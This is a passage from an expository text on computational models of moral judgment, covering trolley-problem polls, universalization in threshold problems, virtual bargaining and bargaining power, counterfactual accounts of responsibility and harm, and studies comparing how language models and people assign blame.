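- In Loop, a switch sends the trolley onto a side loop that leads back to the five workers. A large man on the loop stops it with his body.
- In Beckon, you beckon to a large man, who steps in front of the trolley and stops it.
- In Wave, you wave five workers off the track. A sixth worker sees you, steps onto the track and dies.
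- In Bus, you push a large man onto a suicide bomber who is about to board a crowded bus. Both die, but five passengers survive.

The table shows the share of students who thought one should act, and how learning that a friend or roommate had acted would affect their trust in that person. Switch is the side-track case. Railton gives no trust ratings for Loop.

| Case | Physical force | Victim is a means | Should act | Would trust more | Would trust less |
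|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | 85% | 26% | 18% |
| Loop | No | Yes | 90% | – | – |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | 41% | 0% | 78% |
| Beckon | No | Yes | 42% | 0% | 79% |
| Wave | No | No | 87% | 20% | 13% |
| Bus | Yes | Yes | 70% | 41% | 20% |

A stored aversion to physical force can't explain this pattern. Most students approved of the push in Bus and disapproved of beckoning, which involves no force. Beckoning and waving are almost the same movement, yet twice as many students approved of waving. Loop conflicts with other parts of the theories. In Loop, the man's death comes before the rescue, as it does with the trapdoor, so pruning should make Loop less acceptable than Switch. A low stored value for the subgoal "harm a person" should have the same effect. But the students approved of Loop and Switch about equally.

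Railton thinks the students were judging what kind of person could do such a thing. Luring a man to his death with a friendly gesture takes the same callousness as pushing him. The trust ratings differed from the moral judgments, since 41% of students said one should push the man off the footbridge but none would trust a friend more for having done it.

Railton's polls were informal, with about 30 to 45 students who saw each other's answers. The Bus dilemma also differs from the footbridge dilemma in many ways; for example, everyone in the city lives under the threat of bombing in Bus. A defender of the habit theory could reply that fighting off an attacker is a different state from an ordinary push and has its own stored value. Researchers who later repeated the study with larger and more diverse samples found a confound that had probably influenced Railton's results. In their version, people's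 judgments depended both on physical force and on whether the harm was a means or a side effect. A rich world model may therefore contribute to these intuitions alongside the features that Cushman and Crockett set out to explain.

### Does planning make people utilitarian?

Crockett herself says that the match in these theories between planning and utilitarian judgments, and between habit and obedience to rules, is only superficial. She says that judgments against sacrificing one person probably come from interactions between the processes.

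The planner in the example above counts only lives, so it gives the push a value of 4. A planner that counts more than lives can reject the push without any habit or reflex. If it also predicts that friends will stop trusting anyone who pushes a man to his death, and counts this as a loss of 5, the push scores −1 and the planner rejects it. A norm penalty of 5 would have the same effect.

Habits can also serve the greater good. An experienced nurse in a disaster may pass over a dying patient to treat five others without stopping to think, because years of training have given that choice a high stored value. And people often have to think carefully to follow a rule, as when a lawyer works out whether answering a question would breach a client's confidence.

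Stored values and Pavlovian responses can make people resist an action even when they know it would have the best consequences, and this probably explains some of the opposition to pushing the man. But a person's refusal doesn't show which process produced it, and increasing the number of people saved wouldn't show this either. If the processes' evaluations are simply added together, saving enough lives will outweigh a habit just as it outweighs a planner's penalty.

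A better test is to change what a familiar action leads to and see whether people adjust at once, like Ruth the planner, or gradually, like Ruth the habit learner. The two-step task uses a similar idea, and researchers have adapted it to choices that hurt other people. People may also use the results of their earlier decisions to learn when to calculate and when to follow a rule.

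## Imagining that everyone did it, or what people would agree to

A planner that predicts only the consequences of its own action can choose an action that would be disastrous if many people took it. For example, one person's decision not to vote almost never changes a national election, and picking one flower does a park no noticeable harm. Raising the planner's welfare weight doesn't help, because the planner correctly predicts that its action will hurt nobody. A norm may forbid such actions, but people also object to them where no norm exists, often by asking, "What if everyone did that?" Psychologists have based models of moral judgment on this question and on the related question of what the affected people would agree to.

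### Threshold problems

In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) study threshold problems, in which an action harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. In their main example, 20 vacationers fish in a lake. A new hook would let each of them catch more, but the fish would die out if too many people used it.

Robbery and driving on the wrong side of the road are different, because even one person who does these things makes others worse off. A planner that cares about others already has a reason not to do them. Threshold problems therefore give the clearest test of whether people think about what would happen if everyone acted the same way, which Levine and colleagues call universalization. In their model, a person judges an action in three steps:

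1. Estimate how many people would do it if they felt free to.
2. Simulate what would happen if they all did.
3. Compare the result with a world in which nobody does it.

The question is what would happen if everyone felt free to do something, which is different from everyone doing it. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but everyone is already free to become one and few people want to.

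The formula for the probability of judging the action acceptable is

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × [U(0) − U(n)] + b))

U(n) is how well things go for the group if n people act, where n is the number who would act if they felt free to. Without the bias b, this is the softmax choice rule applied to two imaginary worlds. The bias is positive for someone inclined to condemn the act and negative for someone inclined to permit it.

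Suppose that each vacationer's catch is normally worth 10 and the hook adds 2. The lake can support up to seven users, but with eight or more, everyone's catch falls to 3. If U(n) is the average catch when n people use the hook, then U(0) is 10, U(4) is 10.4 and U(20) is 3. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. The table shows how likely three models are to permit it when β is 0.5 and b is −1.

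| Others who would like to use the hook | Universalization | Actual consequences | Pessimistic consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 74% | 74% |
| 7 | 8% | 74% | 5% |
| 19 | 8% | 74% | 73% |

The model of actual consequences compares no one using the hook with one person using it, so other people's wishes don't affect its result. The pessimistic model assumes that everyone who wants to use the hook will do so, and calculates what difference John makes. He makes a large difference if he is the eighth user but none if he is the twentieth, because by then the fish are already doomed.

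### The fishing experiments

In one experiment, 608 people judged John's use of the hook or a similar case about gathering mushrooms, clams or game. John had asked all the other vacationers, and none would use the hook. In one version, they had no interest in catching more fish. In the other, they wanted to but held back because they worried about the lake. John's action was harmless either way, yet 76% of participants accepted it in the first version and only 44% in the second.

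The vacationers' restraint in the second version might suggest a norm against the hook. Levine and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 250 people, in which the vacationers always avoided the hook out of loyalty to traditional fishing and did not know that it could endanger the fish. John's action was acceptable to 51% of participants when widespread use would have destroyed the fish, and to 93% when the lake could support any number of hooks. A model based only on how many people hold a norm predicts no difference between these cases.

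Participants also considered the effects on people other than John. In another experiment, John ran a tour boat and could increase his profits by using a new motor oil that would kill the fish if all the fishermen used it too. He would lose nothing if they did, but only 42% of participants thought it was acceptable for him to use the oil when the fishermen also wanted to use it, compared with 71% when they didn't. Some philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant condemn an action if its purpose would fail once everyone acted the same way. That test would permit John to use the oil, so it does not explain these judgments.

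To find out how many people universalize, the researchers asked 350 participants to judge the fishing case six times, with between 0 and 19 other people interested in the hook. Some participants were told that the fish would begin to suffer at 4 users, and others were told 10. Fifty-five percent always accepted John's action, 18% never did, and the other 27% changed their judgment with the number of interested people. In this last group, approval fell most steeply around the threshold they had been given.

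The researchers fitted the formula only to the 27% of participants who had changed their judgments. It fitted this group well with the same β and b for both thresholds, and better still when the researchers used other participants' estimates of the harm instead of assuming a sudden collapse. Because the fit covers only this group, it is little evidence about everyone else. The earlier experiments suggest that a similar share of people, about a third, universalize.

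Many participants were also excluded for failing the control questions, including half of those recruited for the experiment with six judgments. The questions checked, among other things, whether participants believed that nobody else would use the hook. Someone who doubted this would have an ordinary reason to object, so the exclusions remove a confound but make the sample less representative.

Levine and colleagues told 191 children aged 4 to 11 similar stories, such as one about Jimmy, who wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. Children were more likely to accept his taking one when no other child wanted a rock than when all the others wanted one but had decided to leave the path intact. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had thought that such reasoning appeared only in adults, usually after philosophical training. But the effect in children was small. Of the 180 who judged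 two stories, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed their answer as predicted and 11 changed it the other way. The stories did not vary the threshold, so some children may have inferred a norm from the other children's restraint.

### What exactly is everyone doing?

The result of universalizing an action depends on how the action is described. If John uses the hook on July 17, the rule to test could be that everybody may use it, that everybody named John may use it, or that everybody may use it on July 17. Levine and colleagues leave open how people choose among these descriptions. In their experiments, the story supplies both the description and the number of interested people.

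A narrower description usually covers fewer people, so in a threshold problem it can turn a forbidden action into a permitted one. Excluding names and dates doesn't always prevent this. John could propose the rule "use the hook if nobody else is using it", which mentions no names and would never put more than one hook in the lake. With the numbers above, U(1) is 10.1 and U(0) is 10, so the formula favours his rule.

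One objection to John's rule is that it gives the whole benefit to whoever gets there first. If the 20 vacationers talked, they might agree to take turns using seven hooks, which would raise the average catch to 10.7. If they only universalized "use the hook if you want to," they would learn just that this rule is worse than a ban. To arrive at taking turns, they have to consider other rules and ask which one they would all accept.

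### Simulating an agreement

In virtual bargaining, people work out what they would agree to if they could negotiate, then act on it without negotiating. Misyak and Chater (2014) proposed it in *Virtual bargaining* as a theory of how people coordinate. Suppose two players must each choose A or B without talking. If both choose A, the first gets 10 and the second gets 9. If both choose B, the first gets 1 and the second gets 11. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. The second player would prefer B but can predict that the first would never agree to it, so both choose A.

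*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to breaking rules. In the experiments, a stranger offers Hank money to damage his neighbour's property, for example by painting the house blue, and Hank can't ask the neighbour first. If the neighbour would accept $2,000 to have the house painted and the stranger offers $1 million, Hank and the neighbour could easily have made a deal. Under the model, Hank may therefore paint the house, provided he pays the neighbour. If the stranger offers only $100, no deal is possible, so Hank should refuse.

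Each of 360 participants judged ten kinds of damage, from a painted mailbox to a demolished house. Another 100 people estimated how much compensation an owner would demand. As the model predicts, participants were more likely to accept the damage when the stranger offered more and when owners would demand less. Still, about 60% rejected every offer they saw. They may have been following a strict rule about property or imagining a neighbour who would never agree.

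A planner that adds up welfare would also accept large offers for small damage, but the payments help to separate the two explanations. Many participants thought that Hank should give the neighbour half the money, even for a painted mailbox, while others chose an amount that would cover the damage. If Hank gave the neighbour's money a fixed weight below 1, he would keep everything.

In a second experiment, 163 people were asked about a case in which Hank was offered $1 million to paint the house of a stranger, Steve. Someone had also accidentally repainted the house of another stranger, Carol. Forty-two percent said Hank should take the money and pay only Steve, and another 42% said he should refuse the offer. Nobody said he should pay only Carol. Only 2% said he should give the money to charity, although it might do more good there.

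A welfare weight gives Hank no reason to treat Steve and Carol differently. A norm that people should pay for the damage they cause would give him one, without any imagined bargain. That norm would explain paying Steve for a new coat of paint, but it wouldn't explain giving him half a million dollars.

The researchers also varied the neighbour's character. Among 727 participants, more wanted Hank to paint the house and share the money when the neighbour was reasonable than when he was so protective of his house that he would refuse even a deal that benefited him. This suggests that people consider whether the particular neighbour would agree. However, a very protective owner would also suffer more from finding his house painted blue, so concern for his welfare could explain part of the difference.

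An imagined agreement is reliable only if the world model that produces it is accurate. Levine and colleagues note that people can misjudge what others would accept, or persuade themselves that a neighbour would be glad to have bleach on his lawn.

### Whose agreement, and with what power?

People rarely negotiate as equals. The economist John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems that takes this into account. The parties choose the agreement with the highest value of

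(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂)

where U₁ and U₂ are what they get under the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without one. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, describes an evolutionary theory in which the moral sense computes a generalised version of this solution.

Suppose Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Let the ring be worth 100, the watch 10 and getting muddy −6, with nothing for either if they don't cooperate. If Frank climbs down, the product of their gains is 94 × 10 = 940. If Sam does, it is 100 × 4 = 400. So Frank should go, even though total welfare is 104 either way. Sam has more bargaining power because he loses less if they fail to agree.

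In *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, Le Pargneux and Cushman used this story and similar ones in five experiments with 3,025 people. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave a rating of 62 to Sam asking Frank to go down the well and 39 to Frank asking Sam. Averaged over seven stories, the ratings were 60 for the more powerful person and 42 for the less powerful one. When the person refused outright to do the unpleasant job, the ratings were 53 and 32.

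These judgments may not be about power. If Frank goes, the person who gains less ends up with 10 instead of 4, so someone who wanted to protect the worse-off person would also send Frank. Raising the stakes for the weaker person, for example from a $1,000 bonus to a $100,000 bonus, hardly changed how inappropriate it seemed for him to refuse. Le Pargneux and Cushman had expected a larger effect. But under Nash's formula, Frank should go whenever he has more to lose than Sam, no matter how much more.

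Dividing money provides a clearer test because bargaining power and need favour different people. Suppose Ann and Bill can split $100 if they agree. Without an agreement, Ann gets $60 from someone else and Bill gets nothing. Nash's bargaining solution gives Ann $80 and Bill $20, leaving each $20 better off than without a deal. Now suppose instead that a donor has $100 to give them, and that Ann already has $60 and Bill has nothing. To make them equal, the donor should give Ann $20 and Bill $80.

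People seem to switch between these ways of thinking. One study asked 887 people for the morally best split of a fixed amount. Its abstract appears in a US National Science Foundation repository alongside *Moral judgment is sensitive to bargaining power*. Participants' answers closely followed bargaining power in a negotiation, but reversed in a matched case about a donation, favouring equality or redistribution. A model of imagined agreement therefore also has to explain when people treat a situation as a negotiation.

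Contractualists, philosophers who base morality on agreement, disagree about whether power should influence the agreement. Le Pargneux contrasts David Gauthier, whose bargainers pursue their own interests, with John Rawls, whose bargainers choose principles without knowing who they will be. Thomas Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. The experiments show that people often take power into account, but this doesn't make it right.

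Animals and future generations can't bargain, so agreement also leaves them out. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that contractualist models have trouble explaining people's moral judgments about these groups. A planner can include them simply by giving their welfare a weight.

### Shortcuts to an agreement

People can imagine a negotiation between two neighbours but not one among thousands of people. Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, propose that much of moral thinking consists of less computationally demanding ways to approximate what people would agree to. Universalization is one of these, because an action that everyone could feel free to do without harm gives nobody a special privilege. Following a rule or a precedent takes even less computation but is less accurate. Levine and colleagues call such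 shortcuts "model-free", using the term more loosely than when it describes action values learned from reward and punishment.

The imagined agreement can also cover more than one action. Ruth and Sam might work out who should wash up tonight, how much weight each should give to the other's time in general, or a rule that whoever cooks doesn't wash up. The last two take more thought at first, but then Ruth and Sam don't have to bargain again tomorrow.

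The theory implies that people should put in more effort when a mistake would matter more. *Resource-rational moral judgment* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) tested this by varying the stakes in two moral dilemmas. When the stakes were higher, people relied more on an effortful method and less on a general rule. The evidence for large language models was mixed.

This result supports the idea that people ration their effort, but it isn't specific evidence that they are trying to approximate an agreement. *What is Morality for?*, by Lieder, Cheung and Maier, argues that other moral aims, such as producing the best overall consequences, can be combined with limited computation in the same way. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) adds that computing capacity alone does not determine which process people use.

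Researchers have also proposed these methods for artificial agents. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), for example, suggests that social robots and chatbots could represent virtual bargaining as an exchange of competing reasons.

### Adding the result to a plan

Universalization and virtual bargaining both use a world model to simulate hypothetical situations rather than to predict what will happen. Universalization simulates what would happen if everyone felt free to act the same way, while virtual bargaining simulates what people would agree to if they discussed it. A welfare term can't replace either simulation, because it only scores the consequences that the planner actually expects.

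The result can enter the general objective through the norm penalty C. Suppose John gains 2 from using the hook and feels a penalty of 3 times the probability that he judges its use wrong. If three others want the hook, this probability is 23% and the penalty is 0.7, so he uses it. If 19 others want it, the probability is 92% and the penalty is 2.8, so he doesn't. John works out the penalty himself, without observing a norm or being punished.

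He can then store his conclusion as a rule against using the hook, so he doesn't have to repeat the simulation. The rule becomes outdated if most of the vacationers leave and the lake can support everyone who remains.

A planner that universalizes still needs to predict what others will actually do. If the other 19 vacationers are already using the hook and the fish are certain to die out, John's use of the hook is just as wrong under the formula as before, even though stopping would not save the fish. The fishing experiments did not test this case, because John always knew that nobody else would use the hook.

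## Counterfactual simulation in judgments of help, harm and responsibility

Universalization and virtual bargaining help people judge an action by imagining what would happen. Afterwards, people also want to know whether the action helped or harmed someone and who was responsible. A planner's predictions aren't enough to answer these questions, because the answers often depend on facts that nobody knew at the time.

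Suppose Sam has another reading, and there is a 30% chance that the trains won't run that evening. Ruth offers him a lift, which raises his chance of arriving on time from 70% to 100%, and he arrives on time. If the trains didn't run, he would have missed the reading without her, but if they ran normally, he would have arrived on time anyway. So her lift made a difference only if the trains didn't run, though offering it was equally sensible either way.

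Models of these judgments use counterfactual simulation, which has three steps:

1. Keep the facts about what actually happened, including those that came to light later. (The trains ran normally.)
2. Change one thing. (Ruth didn't offer a lift.)
3. Run the world model again. (Sam took the train and arrived on time.)

A hypothetical skips the first step, so it would still include the 30% chance of no trains.

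Even preschool children seem to make such comparisons. In *Whom will Granny thank?*, Bridgers, Yang and colleagues asked them about two people who each caught a falling apple, one above a trash can and the other above a fruit basket. The children judged the person who kept an apple out of the trash more helpful. When the objects were crushed cans, they chose the person who kept one out of the fruit basket. Both people had done the same thing with the same result, so the children must have considered where each object would have landed.

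### Looking back and looking ahead

The counterfactual simulation model began as an account of physical events. When people judge whether billiard ball A caused ball B to roll through a gate, they seem to imagine the scene without ball A. The surer they are that ball B would have missed, the more they agree that ball A caused it to go through. Gerstenberg describes how the model also covers omissions and people who help or hinder each other.

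*That was close!* (Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, 2022) tested whether people judge decisions in the same way. In its game, a player takes either a red or a blue path and wins by reaching a star within ten steps. Most paths have a door that can open or close at random. The two paths always look alike at the start, so neither is the better choice. In one trial, the player took the red path and lost because its door never opened. The door on the blue path opened after six steps, just early enough for the player to have won on that path.

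Fifty participants predicted whether the player would win (the hypothetical question), and another 50 saw the whole game and judged whether the player would have won on the other path (the counterfactual question). The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of each game, with some chance that a door would change or the player would stall. The simulation results correlated with participants' average answers at 0.94 for the counterfactual question and 0.83 for the hypothetical one. The 0.83 correlation depends heavily on a single trial without doors, in which everyone expected a win. In the other trials, the hypothetical answers stayed near the middle of the scale.

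Another 50 participants judged whether the player had won or lost because of the chosen path. Counterfactual simulations explained their answers better than hypothetical ones. The participants therefore based their judgments partly on what they had seen happen to a door the player never reached.

### Red, blue and the star

Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, apply the idea to interactions between two agents. Red tries to reach a star before time runs out. Blue can move boxes, which red can't, and wants either to help red or to hinder it. Both agents plan. Red's reward depends on how close it gets to the star, and blue's reward is

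R(blue) = χ × R(red) − cost of blue's actions

In the experiments, χ (chi) is 1 for a helper and −1 for a hinderer. It is a welfare weight that can be negative.

The agents reason at four levels:

| Level | Agent | How it plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Naive red | Heads for the star without considering blue |
| 1 | Naive blue | Predicts a naive red's moves and helps or hinders it |
| 2 | Sophisticated red | Infers whether blue is helping or hindering, and may wait for blue to move a box |
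| 3 | Sophisticated blue | Predicts a sophisticated red, and may try to seem helpful while hindering it |

The model of an observer watching these agents makes two calculations. It infers blue's intention from blue's moves by inverse planning.

The model also estimates what difference blue made by removing blue from the scene and simulating red's attempt 1,000 times. The difference is the share of simulations that end differently from the actual game. A linear rule then combines the two results:

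responsibility = a + b × intention + c × difference

Here "intention" is how clearly blue intended the outcome that occurred, and a, b and c are numbers the researchers fit to people's judgments.

### Intending an outcome and making a difference

In the first experiment, 200 people in four groups of 50 watched 30 scenes with naive agents. Each group rated blue's intention, whether red would have succeeded without blue, blue's effort, or blue's responsibility. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.93 for intention and 0.97 for the counterfactual question.

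In the second experiment, 150 people in three groups watched 24 scenes with sophisticated agents. In one scene, blue walks to a box and picks it up as if to clear the way, then leaves it where it was. Red has to turn back and runs out of time. Blue hinders red by changing what red believes. The model's predictions correlated with participants' judgments at 0.94 for intention and 0.88 for the counterfactual question.

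Wu and colleagues then tested which ratings best predicted responsibility. The table gives the correlations.

| Predictors | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and difference | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention only | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Difference only | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Effort and difference | 0.74 | Not tested |
| Visible features | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The visible features were the outcome and how far the agents and boxes moved. Effort was a worse predictor than intention because the blue agent can work just as hard to hinder the red agent as to help it.

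The relative weight of intention and difference-making changed between the two experiments. The next table shows the results of applying the fitted rules to four cases, with a clear "yes" entered as 90 out of 100 and a clear "no" as 10.

| Did blue intend the outcome? | Did blue make the difference? | Responsibility, experiment 1 | Responsibility, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87 | 89 |
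| Yes | No | 67 | 45 |
| No | Yes | 32 | 59 |
| No | No | 12 | 15 |

Under the first rule, someone who wanted an outcome that would have happened anyway still gets a lot of responsibility. Participants may have understood the question as partly about praise and blame.

The combined rule also describes the average better than it describes individuals. It was the best model for 30 of the 50 people who rated responsibility in the first experiment but for only 14 of 50 in the second. The others in the second experiment mostly attended to either intention or difference. Wu and colleagues suggest that people were less certain about both in the more complicated scenes and so relied on different cues.

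The correlations for responsibility use other participants' ratings of intention and difference, so they test the rule for combining these judgments separately from the simulations. The evidence that people keep the actual events in mind comes from the game with doors. These experiments do not show this, because their scenes contain no random doors and the simulated red has only a 10% chance at each step of repeating what it really did, so asking how red would have done without blue is almost the same as asking in advance how red would do alone.

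### Blaming the one who was hindered

In the third experiment, 100 people judged 12 pairs of agents. Half the people watched each pair play two rounds, and the other half saw only the second round, in which red always failed. In some pairs, blue had helped red succeed in the first round and tried to help again in the second, but red took a different route. In the others, blue blocked red in exactly the same way in both rounds.

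People who had seen the first round rated red's responsibility at 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 44 among those who hadn't. Blue's average rating fell from 60 to 50. Removing blue from the scene can't explain the rise in red's responsibility, so Wu and colleagues instead simulated how red would have done if it had learned from the first round what to expect of blue. The results correlated with red's responsibility ratings at 0.79.

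Wu and colleagues connect this to victim blaming, in which people fault a victim for not having known better. The model suggests that such judgments can arise when an observer imagines a more cautious victim and sees that the victim could have made a difference, even if the person who did the harm could have prevented it more easily.

### Which results did the agent intend?

An observer only has to work out whether Blue is helping or hindering, but in a trolley problem, an observer may want to know whether the agent intended the rescue, the death or both. In *Inference of intention and permissibility in moral decision making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) infer these intentions from counterfactual contrasts in influence diagrams, which use arrows to show how actions affect events and how events affect what the agent values.

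The basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome if removing it would change the plan. Suppose again that saving the five is worth 5 and the man's death −1. When the man is on the side track, removing his death raises the score of flipping the switch from 4 to 5. The agent would still flip it, so the death is a side effect. Removing the rescue lowers the score to −1. The agent would then leave the switch alone, so it intended the rescue.

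In the trapdoor case, the rescue would not happen if the man did not collide with the trolley. Opening the trapdoor would then achieve nothing, so the agent must have intended the collision. The test has to remove the event together with its effects. If it only stopped counting the man's death as bad, opening the trapdoor would score 5 and his death would look like a side effect here too.

This contrast uses the agent's plan to separate means from side effects, whereas Crockett's pruning theory uses how far a planner searches. A familiar difficulty is that the agent needs the man's body to stop the trolley but doesn't need him to die. The plan would work just as well if he survived the collision, so a strict test implies that the agent never intended to kill him. To avoid this implication, a modeller has to treat the collision and the death as one event.

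Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that their model quantitatively accounts for people's judgments of intention and permissibility in both well-known and new trolley problems. Intention can't fully explain judgments of permissibility, since most of Railton's students approved of using the man's body in Loop.

### Measuring harm

A doctor's patients may do equally well on two treatments, one of which kills people who would otherwise have lived. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a way to measure the difference:

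harm = Σ P(y* | what happened) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, and y* is an outcome that might have followed if the agent had taken a default action, such as giving no treatment. The formula multiplies the probability of each y* by how much better it would have been for the patient than y. Outcomes no better than y count as zero. Benefit is calculated the same way, with the utilities of y and y* swapped.

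Suppose that half of all patients recover without treatment, and that survival is worth 1 and death 0. Treatments A and B in the table are from Richens and colleagues, and C is a more extreme variant.

| Treatment | Survival | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: saves 60% of those who would have died and hurts nobody | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| B: cures everyone except the 20% who have a fatal allergy to it | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
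| C: saves everyone who would have died but kills 40% of those who would have recovered | 80% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The harm of B is 0.1 because half of the allergic patients would have recovered untreated. In every row, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which is how much the treatment raises the chance of survival. Richens and colleagues prove that this equality holds in general. A planner that maximises expected welfare is therefore indifferent between the three treatments.

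Counting only survivors in a trial would not distinguish them either. With 50% survival untreated and 80% treated, the harm could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Doctors never see the same patient both treated and untreated, so they need a causal model, such as knowledge of the allergy, to narrow that range.

### A planner that avoids doing harm

To make a planner averse to harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the expected harm from the expected utility. With any λ above 0, the planner ranks A above B and B above C. If C is the only treatment, it scores 0.8 − 0.2λ, against 0.5 for no treatment. A planner with a λ above 1.5 would therefore withhold C, even though C would save three more of every ten patients.

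This differs from disliking risk. In an example from the same paper, Alice has an $80 investment that will return $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to the return for certain, or cancel the investment and give back the $80.

An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An assistant with a penalty for variance never chooses the certain $10. It enlarges the investment if the penalty is small and cancels the investment if the penalty is larger, because its score includes the risk that Alice had already taken. An assistant with a penalty for harm takes the certain $10 if the penalty's weight, λ, is above about 12. This trade causes no harm because it leaves Alice $10 better off however the market moves.

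Richens and colleagues also applied their method to a model of the drug aripiprazole, based on data from randomised trials. The dose that reduced symptoms most was 19.3 mg a day. With a λ of 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Some lower doses cut the expected harm by 90% and the expected improvement by only 2%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would have done without the drug.

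Richens and colleagues prove that no reward based only on the situation, the action and the outcome is safe in every environment. This includes rewards that penalize harmful actions without using counterfactuals, for example by counting a death after treatment B as worse than a death after treatment A. If the person's welfare depends enough on the outcome, the effects of the actions could change in a way that makes the agent choose a needlessly harmful one, even after retraining. The proof does not establish how often such changes would occur in practice.

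### Better or worse than what?

The amount of harm depends on the default action. Suppose a doctor who ought to give treatment A gives nothing, and the patient dies. The default is A, which would have given the patient a 60% chance of living, so the harm is 0.6. If a passer-by with no duty to help does nothing and the patient dies, the natural default is no treatment, so the harm is 0. The passer-by failed to benefit the patient, which may still be wrong.

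In this example, norms help to set the default, so they affect the calculation of harm before anyone subtracts a penalty for breaking them. But the default isn't always what the agent should have done. If a doctor follows the guidelines by giving B and the patient dies of the allergy, using B as the default would give a harm of 0, because B would be compared with itself. To tell whether the drug harmed the patient, we have to compare it with no treatment. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever is asking the question.

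Judgments of help have the same ambiguity. When Ruth drives Sam to his reading on a night without trains, he would have missed it if nobody had offered him a lift, but if another friend would have driven him, Ruth made no difference to whether he arrived. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg consider replacing the person with someone else, and report that how easily someone could have been replaced affects how much responsibility people assign to them.

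### When several causes would each have been enough

Removing one cause can be misleading when another would have taken its place. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs even without Alice, so comparing the two outcomes implies that she did him no harm. Richens and colleagues deal with this by measuring direct harm. They remove Alice's theft but hold fixed the fact that Eve didn't steal anything. Bob then keeps his clubs in the imagined world, so Alice's theft counts as harm.

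Holding other people's actions fixed isn't always right. Richens and colleagues discuss two cases with the same causal structure:

- Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2.
- Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice can't reach them, so she shoots Bob to give him a painless death.

Most people would probably say that Alice harmed Bob by robbing him, which fits the direct harm. The shooting also did direct harm, but it left Bob better off than he would have been otherwise, so the total harm is 0. Richens and colleagues think total harm is the right measure for the shooting, because Alice shot Bob to prevent what Eve would have done. The causal model is the same for both cases, so it can't determine which kind of harm to use, and an observer also has to consider Alice's reasons.

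A rule that let an observer hold any event fixed would count too much as harm. In another of their examples, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. The soldier dies either way, but if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would seem to have saved him.

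When many people contribute to an outcome, removing any one of them may change nothing. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) draw on a rule by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern that allows for degrees of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the person's action decisive. Suppose John and the 19 other vacationers all use the new fishing hook on the lake, which can support only seven users. John would have been decisive if 12 of the others had stopped, so k is 12 and his responsibility is 1/13, or about 0.08. If there had been only eight users, each would have had a responsibility of 1. These values don't have to add up to 1, because the rule measures how close each person came to making the difference.

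### How language models assign responsibility

Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, compared people with three OpenAI language models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In each of 55 scenarios, two contestants try to lift a box together. Each contestant's force is their strength multiplied by their effort, and the pair lifts the box if their combined force is at least its weight.

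Suppose the box weighs 7. Ann has a strength of 10 and makes a 30% effort, while Bill has a strength of 5 and makes a 60% effort. Each produces a force of 3, so they fail. They deserve equal blame if we judge them by force, but Ann tried less hard, and they would have succeeded if she had raised her effort to 40%, whereas Bill would have needed 80%. If their efforts had been higher by some random amount, Ann would have changed the outcome 87% of the time and Bill 53%. A model that averages actual effort with these counterfactuals gives Ann a blame score of 0.69 and Bill 0.36.

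People's judgments of blame and credit closely followed this mixed model, with correlations of 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. Overall, force best explained the language models' answers. GPT-4's answers correlated with force at 0.71 for failures and 0.82 for successes. When two contestants produced the same force, all three language models gave them similar blame or credit, while people blamed the stronger one more for a failure and gave the weaker one more credit for a success.

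The language models may seem more humanlike on successes alone than they do overall. GPT-4's credit for successful lifts correlated with people's at 0.90, but its blame for failures correlated at only 0.46.

In a second experiment, people and language models judged how large a bonus each contestant should get. The models' bonuses again mostly followed force. People's bonuses followed actual effort, with correlations of 0.98 for failures and 0.97 for successes, and counterfactuals were not needed to explain them. This difference between rewarding output and rewarding effort is not evidence that the models were unable to reason about counterfactuals.

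In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues repeated the test of blame and credit with ten language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Larger models generally agreed more with people about failures, but force still best explained the judgments of most of them. All ten date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may judge differently. The prompts also gave the models no reason to value effort over results. Xiang and colleagues suggest telling the models that the contestants will work together again, which would make each contestant's willingness to try more relevant.

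## Experiments that separate planning from habit

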